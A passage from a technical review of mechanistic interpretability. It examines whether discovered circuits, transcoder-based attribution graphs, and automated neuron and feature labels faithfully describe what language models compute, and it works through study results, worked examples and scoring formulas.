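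A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two analyses picked at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that a large circuit in the early layers performs the task. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that a small circuit in the late layers performs it. Mahale regards these two claims as contradictory.

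Agreeing on one setting would not solve the problem. Of the seven choices, the metric had the most influence, but the claims still differed in 59.4% of pairs when the metric was held fixed. Circuit size mattered more than any of them. Among circuits of equal size, the claims differed in 27.5% of pairs.

Much of the apparent contradiction between early and late layers is a difference between large and small circuits. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same claim, and they account for most of the 3,107 analyses behind the most common claim. Random circuits that large also lead to only one claim, because they touch every head and MLP layer in the model. A large circuit that lies mainly in the early layers may well include the late heads that make up a small circuit. The 27.5% is therefore a fairer estimate of how much analysts would disagree about where the behaviour is located,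 though it still exceeds the 20% limit Mahale set in advance.

Random circuits of the same size as the discovered ones gave different claims in 42.3% of pairs, so the search did find something stable. Pooling circuits of all sizes makes the random ones seem more stable than the discovered ones, but only because of the mix of sizes.

A more serious limitation is that the threshold discarded only 0.3% of the analyses that used comprehensiveness (removing the circuit) but 77.9% of those that used sufficiency (running it alone). Analyses using comprehensiveness therefore produced 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%. A circuit can score well on comprehensiveness without reproducing the behaviour. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest were right on about 51% of the prompts, where guessing between the two names would give 50%. The study shows that defensible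 analyses lead to different conclusions, but not how many different circuits would pass a strict test of faithfulness, and it covers only one model and one task.

### Different edges, same performance

Two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, then a sixth word, ten other words, and the first five again. It must then produce the sixth word. The rule is the same for any words, so the researchers could draw them from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four. They ran the search three times for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which gave the 75 circuits.

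The circuits looked specialised, with the average overlap between circuits from different conditions ranging from 76% of their combined edges in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. Judging by the edges alone, a reader might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by partly different mechanisms.

To test that conclusion, the researchers started from the edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges found for only one condition, and measured accuracy on all five. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own condition and by 73 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. Edges belonging to a mechanism for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, the added edges also helped other conditions nearly as much as their own.

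This result would mean little if the test could not detect real specialisation, so the researchers checked it on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one cue the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and under the other it had to answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

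Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78% to 93% of cases. But two circuits that are each right 92% of the time would agree on about 85% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated:

0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.85

On their own conditions, the circuits in these four models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the circuits would still agree about 79% to 92% of the time, so the reported agreement adds almost no information beyond the accuracy. The experiment with added edges is much better evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that even this experiment does not settle whether the model has several independent routes to the answer or the search keeps selecting different pieces of one route.

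### Do the two studies conflict?

Mahale rejected the possibility that the circuits in the first study were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, because such circuits should make largely the same mistakes and these did not. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but accuracy alone would produce nearly all of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

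The studies disagree about whether structurally different circuits are interchangeable, but their samples of circuits were very different. For its main results, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used one search method and one type of ablation, and varied only the words and the random draws. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale also varied the method, and included circuits that barely perform the task.

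*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared its main search, which removed edges one at a time, with EAP-IG, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. In the largest model, circuits from the main search were right 88% of the time, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size were right 2% of the time. So circuits from one well-tuned search may be interchangeable with each other but far from interchangeable with circuits from a different search.

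Two circuits that preserve different fragments of one mechanism would also fail on different prompts, so a kappa near zero does not prove that the mechanisms are different, either. To settle this, someone would have to take circuits from many kinds of search, keep only those that pass the same strict faithfulness test, and apply both the kappa and the transfer test to them.

### Consistency and specificity

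*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines two other properties of circuits. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of the task. It is specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would. The researchers measured both properties on six tasks in five models, using EAP-IG and a similar method called RelP. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

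| Parts | Search method | Consistency: median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Specificity: extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific. In one three-billion-parameter model, 17 parts appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. These layers probably do work that the model needs for almost any task. Circuits of neurons were specific, but the neurons varied so much between examples that the task's circuit covered little of any one example. Indirect object identification was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.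 In one model, the researchers also tried circuits of features, which behaved much like circuits of neurons.

High consistency does not make a circuit identifiable. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. It would therefore be easier to tell whether two of these circuits came from the same method than whether they came from the same task.

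The 89% in the table and the 4% in Mahale's study don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The 89% is for whole components, of which the models have between 234 and 1,188, and comes from analysing different examples with one method. The 4% is for tens of thousands of edges and comes from different analyses. Two selections coincide much more easily when they consist of a few large parts.

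### Same outputs or same internal steps

The circuits {A} and {B} tie because the score measures only what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, also compares the intermediate activations. {A} no longer ties with {A, B} by that standard, because when X is 1, B is 0 in the circuit {A} but 1 in the model.

A behavioural score is strong evidence about the model's reasoning only if something like Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption holds. The A-or-B model is another counterexample to that assumption. Explanatory faithfulness doesn't need the assumption because it compares the intermediate steps directly.

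But matching the model's activations, like matching its outputs, does not show that an explanation describes the right computation. Suppose someone says that the model computes Y as "A *and* B" when it actually computes "A *or* B". On ordinary inputs A and B are always equal, so the explanation gets the output and every intermediate value right. But if we force A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1 and the explanation predicts 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that an explanation should match the model's causal structure at each stage. This stronger requirement rules out "and", but we can check it only by intervening on the model.

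Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe there is a unique true explanation, the "ur-explanation", which is an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. They argue that an explanation is likewise probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the activations at every layer and its parts respond to interventions as representations should.

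This need not conflict with the results of Méloux and colleagues, because there is a fact about how Y depends on A and B even though the ordinary outputs fit three different circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers who believe a network implements one particular algorithm still need evidence that singles it out. But the argument from miracles is a weak guide to evidence when a model has redundant parts. {A} predicts every output perfectly, which is no miracle because B does the same job.

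Stricter tests of internal steps do not always single out one explanation. In an interchange intervention, a researcher replaces an internal value with its value on another input and checks whether the explanation predicts the new output. Forcing A to 1 is an example, since A would be 1 if X were 1. In the small model, such tests distinguish between the explanations that had tied. But they score one proposed explanation at a time, and an incompatible explanation may score just as well. The risk is greater when researchers are allowed to match an algorithm's steps to the network's activations in very flexible ways.

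In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead ask whether two models share an interpretation. Their conditions for this depend on how similar the models' internal representations are, so equal outputs alone would not be enough.

### Statistical tests against random circuits

The dead salmon in the title of the 2025 paper comes from a real experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar check for interpretability methods: run the method on networks with random weights and see whether it finds an explanation there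 too. The chance of a result at least this good without any learned mechanism is then estimated as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to extract information from activations. At every layer of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Comparing them only with guessing would have given a misleading impression of what the model had learned.

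Researchers more often compare a circuit with random circuits in the same trained model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random selections with the same number of edges. This test is easy to pass, because randomly selected edges may not even connect the input to the output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a stricter comparison, with random sets that have the same numbers of heads and MLP layers as the circuit. For one task, judging logical expressions, removing the circuit did little more damage than removing such a random set, even though the same parts recurred across examples.

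Researchers can also test statistically whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and minimal, as Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024. Many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that passing at an appropriate significance level gives us reason to think a circuit is explanatorily faithful as well. That conclusion seems too strong, because a circuit with a shared first step and only one of two routes would pass both tests while omitting the other route.

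A comparison with random circuits can show that a circuit is better than chance, but not that no other circuit is as good. Researchers can look for alternatives by repeating the search and comparing the results, but what they find depends on how they combine the circuits. {A} and {B} share no parts, so keeping only what they have in common leaves an empty circuit, which explains nothing, while the two together give the right answer. Something similar happened in the largest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where the edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, but those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it.

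Mahale proposes that a provider may file a claim in an official document only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. The most lenient version of this rule requires 80% support, and the most common claim in the study had 41%. Such a rule would prevent analysts from choosing the settings that give the answer they want. But analyses can also agree because they share a bias. If every search on the A-or-B model began by removing A, found that the output stayed the same and left A out, all of them would return {B}, and the claim that B alone produces the output would pass with 100% support.

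## What is being tested when the explanation describes a substitute for the model?

Unlike a circuit, which is made of the model's own parts, an attribution graph is made mostly of parts of a second network that imitates the model. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this kind of explanation in 2025. If the second network works differently from the model, even a flawless account of that network will be wrong about the model.

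### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers because they think single neurons mix too many unrelated concepts to be readable. The replacement is called a cross-layer transcoder. It has its own set of features for each layer. A feature reads the residual stream at its layer, and if its input passes a threshold, it contributes to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The prediction for the third layer, for example, is

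contributions of features in layer 1 + contributions of features in layer 2 + contributions of features in layer 3

Training reduces the prediction error and penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any given token. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, had 30 million, with 235 active per token.

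The replacement model uses these predictions in place of all the MLP outputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up across layers, because errors in earlier layers distort the input to later ones.

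A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run, along with the numbers by which it rescales its activations. At each token and layer, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. The local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but this is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also produce an exact match, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output.

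The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum:

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + contributions from tokens and error terms

Here a₁ is the activation of an earlier feature and w₁ is the strength of its connection on this prompt. Each term of the sum is an edge in the graph. Error terms have no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace an answer back past one.

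Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning program usually removes about 90% of the nodes while keeping roughly 80% of the influence on the output. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram with a few labelled boxes.

### The completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error terms. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of the rescaled weights along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the influences of all paths from that node to the output.

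The completeness score is the share of inputs that come from features or tokens instead of error terms, with more weight for inputs to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output carried by paths that start at a token and pass only through features.

Suppose a token activates feature A, A contributes to feature B, and B contributes to the output. Error terms supply the rest of the input to B and to the output.

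| Node | Input from features or tokens | Input from error terms | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Feature B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Output | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

replacement = 1.00 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

completeness = (0.60 × 1.00 + 0.80 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.80) / (0.60 + 0.80 + 1) = 0.83

The replacement score drops quickly as paths get longer. In a chain of five nodes that each get 90% of their input from the previous node, completeness is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

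Ameisen and colleagues list both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With cross-layer transcoders, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the MLP output of their own layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The 0.61 and 0.37 come from this one prompt, although a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), presents them as general results. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on average over a set of 260 prompts.

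Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes in the graph to 0.70 with 55 nodes, the number left by the default settings, and to 0.58 with 27 nodes.

A graph's completeness score measures how little of the local replacement model's computation passes through error terms. This differs from the completeness of a circuit, which is whether the circuit contains every part that the model uses, and computing the score doesn't involve ablating anything. If a transcoder predicted every MLP output perfectly, both scores would be 1, even if it computed those outputs in a different way from the model. The attention patterns are copied from the model and don't count as errors either, so a graph can score 1 without explaining why the model attended to one word rather than another.

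High scores do not guarantee an informative graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and got "satisfying insight" from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call this judgement hard to quantify, and the case studies they published are successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the method failed, in which the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

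*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns against combining these results into an estimate of how much of a model remains unexplained, because they measure different things. In the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, while 39% of the influence in the "telephone" graph came from error terms. We also can't ignore the errors as noise, since the survey cites an earlier study of feature circuits in which removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

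### Same outputs, different computation

We can draw a conclusion about the original model from a graph only if three claims are true. Each can be false even if the other two are true.

| Claim | How to test it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute gives the same outputs as the model | Run both on new prompts, without error terms | They predict different next tokens |
| The substitute computes its outputs in the same way | Make the same change inside both and compare the effects | They agree until somebody changes an activation |
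| The pruned graph describes the substitute | Measure the influence lost in pruning and grouping | The graph omits features that the substitute needs |

The diagrams that readers see are the least tested part. Ameisen and colleagues leave out features they consider necessary but boring, such as one for "this is a math problem", and deliberately don't measure whether the remaining features are sufficient.

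Agreement on a prompt is weak evidence that the local replacement model computes its output as the original model does, because the error terms guarantee that agreement. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 10 on some prompt and the transcoder predicts 8. An error term of 2 makes the two match exactly. If a researcher then changes an earlier activation, the MLP's output might fall to 6 and the transcoder's prediction to 7. The error term is constant, so the local replacement model outputs 7 + 2 = 9, which is 3 more than the MLP's output.

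Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a case where the outputs match on the training data but the computation differs. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number x:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A transcoder trained on random lists recovered almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that activates on p and outputs p, and the ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they did not activate on it. This lowers the penalty on activity, because one feature is active instead of three. But the original model has not memorised p and processes it like any other list.

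The new feature has the form

p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Let λ be 1 and b be 2. On p the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder correctly outputs p. Now lower the first number to 0.5. The original model returns 0.5, 1, 1 for the first three numbers. The feature's activation falls to 0.5, so if no other feature responds, the transcoder returns 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. An explanation based on this feature would wrongly imply that the original model's second output depends on the first number.

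To fix this, Olah trained the transcoder to match both the outputs and how they respond to small changes in the input. This removed the memorising feature in the toy model. Olah calls the note very preliminary and doubts that the match should be perfect in a real model, where neurons shared between concepts would add irrelevant responses.

Olah also mentions that a transcoder has to predict the result of every layer, not only the final output, which limits how far its computation can diverge from the model's. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same program.

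### Features that skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders weaken that safeguard because a feature in an early layer can directly produce the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a small model that computes a logical rule in known steps. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections.

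For example, a model's first layer might compute whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and its second layer might check that both are true. If each letter is 0 or 1, the answer is yes for four of the 16 possible inputs. Four first-layer features in the substitute could each detect one of those four inputs and write both the intermediate results and the final answer. The graph would then omit the second step, even though the model needs it to answer.

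The penalty on activity can favour such shortcuts. In Ameisen and colleagues' formula, the penalty for an active feature depends on the length of one long vector that combines its outputs to all layers. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles this length, because it grows with the square root of the number of layers. One early feature that writes to several layers can therefore incur a smaller penalty than a new feature in each layer.

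Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction found in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another over several layers. If the original model also relies on this reinforcement, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

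Shortcuts can also raise the replacement score, since shorter paths give error terms fewer chances to enter. Part of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage on that score could therefore come from skipping steps that the model actually performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and nobody knows the true circuits in those models, so the per-layer transcoder's explanation could also be the wrong one.

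Perturbation experiments test the computation more directly. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The graph predicts how strongly one feature influences another. These predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects (1 would mean that both rank the pairs in the same order), which is good enough for finding hypotheses to test.

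They also compared the effects of making the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The effects then diverged further with each layer, more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders matched the original's outputs better but were slightly less faithful by this measure, so a replacement that matches the outputs better doesn't necessarily match the computation better.

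### Replacing Texas with California

The best-known test of an attribution graph starts from the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this prompt with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to "Austin", bypassing Texas.

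If the Texas features carry the intermediate step, replacing them with features for another state should change the answer to that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The features come from the transcoder, but the original model produces the answer. The researchers change the original model's MLP outputs up to a chosen layer by the amount the altered features would contribute, and its later layers compute the rest of the output. Šekrst and Geld point out that this makes the test partly independent of the substitute, since a substitute that misrepresented the model would tend to predict effects that don't appear. The researchers had also named and grouped the features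 before measuring the effects.

In other interventions, suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give completions that were not capitals, so the request for a capital matters too. Suppressing the Dallas features led to other state capitals. These results make it less likely that the California features favoured "Sacramento" merely because the two words often occur together, whatever the question was.

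The experiment does not show whether the model itself has a separate unit for "Texas". The model's own representation could combine the state with its cities, its region and much else, and the transcoder's features could be only one way of dividing it up. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the intervention reduces the problem of the substitute but does not remove it. The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much the normal answer depends on it, since the direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" may also contribute.

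The strength of the intervention also matters. To change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values rather than to zero. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. They also held the attention patterns fixed, so their results leave out any effect a change would have had through attention. The direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from how the researchers carry out the intervention, so predictions of it could hardly fail. The effects further along the chain and on the final output are more informative.

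Predicting an unexpected answer is a harder test. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95 when the features for the final digit 6 were suppressed, and 91 when those for the final digit 9 were suppressed. Adding the remaining final digit to itself could explain the 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the second answer should then have been 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into such numbers.

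### Replications, and graphs that include attention

Several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues report that versions for Gemma-2-2B, Llama, Qwen3-4B and GPT-2 reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, but they had gaps and unreadable parts, and often contained too many error terms to trace the important steps. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them.

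The replications also revealed a problem that would not show up in the scores. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but the graphs for addition contain features for particular combinations of digits, like entries in a lookup table. A transcoder can get each sum right and still hide the structure that connects them. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can describe how the model computes 57 + 39 without giving a general method for addition.

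Better outputs do not always produce a better graph. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, though it should have risen if it measured the same thing.

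*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator. It runs its ablations in the original model because a graph can be consistent with its local replacement model and still mispredict the original. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) makes graphs of long conversations manageable by using one node per feature for each turn instead of each token. In 300 conversations, the strongest edges almost always had the same sign as the effect of changing the earlier feature in the model. This supports using the edges to estimate small effects, but it does not show that the model computes with whole turns.

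The most important extension concerns attention. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph connected the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but didn't show why the model attended to that word, because the researchers had copied the attention patterns without explaining them.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention by pairs of features. The score that sets how much a head attends from one position to another can be written as a sum over pairs, apart from constants and error terms:

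(activation of a feature here) × (activation of a feature there) × (strength of the pair in this head)

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" in those heads, the model stopped repeating the name and instead predicted other typical aunts' names. To get this effect, they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they held the remaining heads' attention fixed, so other heads had probably been compensating, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

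The method also filled a gap in the explanation of how the model answers multiple-choice questions. When asked in what year World War II ended, the model chose option B, 1945, but the first graph did not show what made it attend to that option. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option. Their graph only partly shows where those features come from.

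Tracing attention in this way changes what the graph describes. Kamath and colleagues use features that describe the residual stream at each layer, and they keep the model's own MLP layers instead of replacing them with a transcoder. This largely avoids using a substitute that computes differently from the model. But the effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so the graph can only approximate them near the activations on the prompt being studied, and its edges may not hold if those activations change a lot.

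Another approach divides up the model's own weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a method that split about 28 million parameters of a small language model into 38,912 simple components and marked which ones mattered for each token. The unmarked components were supposed to be removable in any combination, but a search for the most damaging combinations found some whose removal drastically changed the output.

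## Do written descriptions of neurons and activations say what they do?

Readers understand an attribution graph through the names on its boxes, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Since 2023, another language model has often written those names. Researchers mostly judge a name by how well it predicts when a neuron or feature is active. Newer methods produce several passages about a whole activation, and their developers score the text by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. Neither score directly measures what the neuron or activation does to the model's output.

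### Predicting a neuron from its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, and GPT-4 wrote a short label for each neuron from the 20 texts that activated it most. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using only the label and some text to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This method tests simulatability for a single neuron instead of for the model's output.

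A wrong label for a neuron can get a perfect score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Suppose the text is "The team won in 2000. They lost in 2001."

| | "2000" | "2001" | The nine other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted activation | 10 | 10 | 0 |
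| Real activation | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation over the first sentence alone is 1, even though the prediction of 10 is too high, because correlation ignores scale. Over both sentences it is 0.67, so the score depends on whether the sample includes "2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does, so the wrong label would almost always score 1.

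Even on this lenient test, the vast majority of the labels for the 307,200 neurons scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8 and tested the labels of 300 of them, chosen at random. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each label and checked whether the neuron activated on those words. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered it. The neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

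So the best labels were partly accurate, but much less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests. Vague wording is part of the problem. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't make clear which foods it excludes. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. A simulator has to guess, so the score depends on the simulator as well as the label.

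Even a perfect prediction of a neuron's activations would leave its effects open. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It might tell later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The label "periods" would get the same score in both cases. Bills and colleagues also devised a score that involves the model's output:

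ablation score = 1 − (change in output when the predicted activations replace the real ones) / (change in output when the neuron's mean replaces them)

This score took a lot of compute, so the paper mostly used the correlation. Like the correlation, it wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of period neuron. If a label predicts every activation exactly, replacing the real activations with the predicted ones changes nothing in the output, so the label scores 1 whatever the neuron does.

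Huang and colleagues tested the neurons' effects with interchange interventions. For example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but some of its neurons get the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. In most of the experiments, which covered numbers, verb tenses, times and places, swapping the neurons whose labels best matched the concept had about as much effect as swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect.

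This result is evidence against using the labels to decide what to change in a model, but it does not show that the individual labels are false. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted. Even in the first layer, producing 80% of the effect required swapping the fifth or so of neurons that best tracked the relevant words. If several hundred neurons together produce a behaviour, a correct label for one of them would seem useless when that neuron is tested alone.

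### Features that miss part of their concept

Researchers now often label features instead of neurons. Many features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. People usually name such a feature by reading texts that activate it. If all of those texts are harmful requests, they may reasonably name it "harmful requests" without knowing how many harmful requests don't activate it.

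In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 short excerpts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The method doesn't use a label for the feature, so a badly worded label can't cause a low result.

They applied it to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (just under 2%) at 0.2 or less. To check whether the problem was in the features rather than the generated texts, people compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the activating examples,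 and gave real activating texts the same rating 83% of the time.

The 6% applies only to features that passed a filter. In dictionaries of this size, Tian and colleagues excluded up to 79% of the features for being too rare or for not activating on shortened versions of their own examples. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, although larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better. One known cause is that a general feature such as "math" can fail to activate on a text about algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature activates instead.

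If a "harmful requests" feature activates on only half of all harmful requests, ablating it is evidence only about how the model handles that half. Because of the feature's name, readers may wrongly apply the result to all harmful requests.

### Texts that rebuild an activation

A label describes one neuron or feature over many inputs. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes everything in the residual stream at one layer and one token, for one input. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads those passages and outputs a vector. Training rewards the pair for making this vector match the original activation, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

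FVE = 1 − (average squared distance between activation and reconstruction) / (average squared distance between activation and mean activation)

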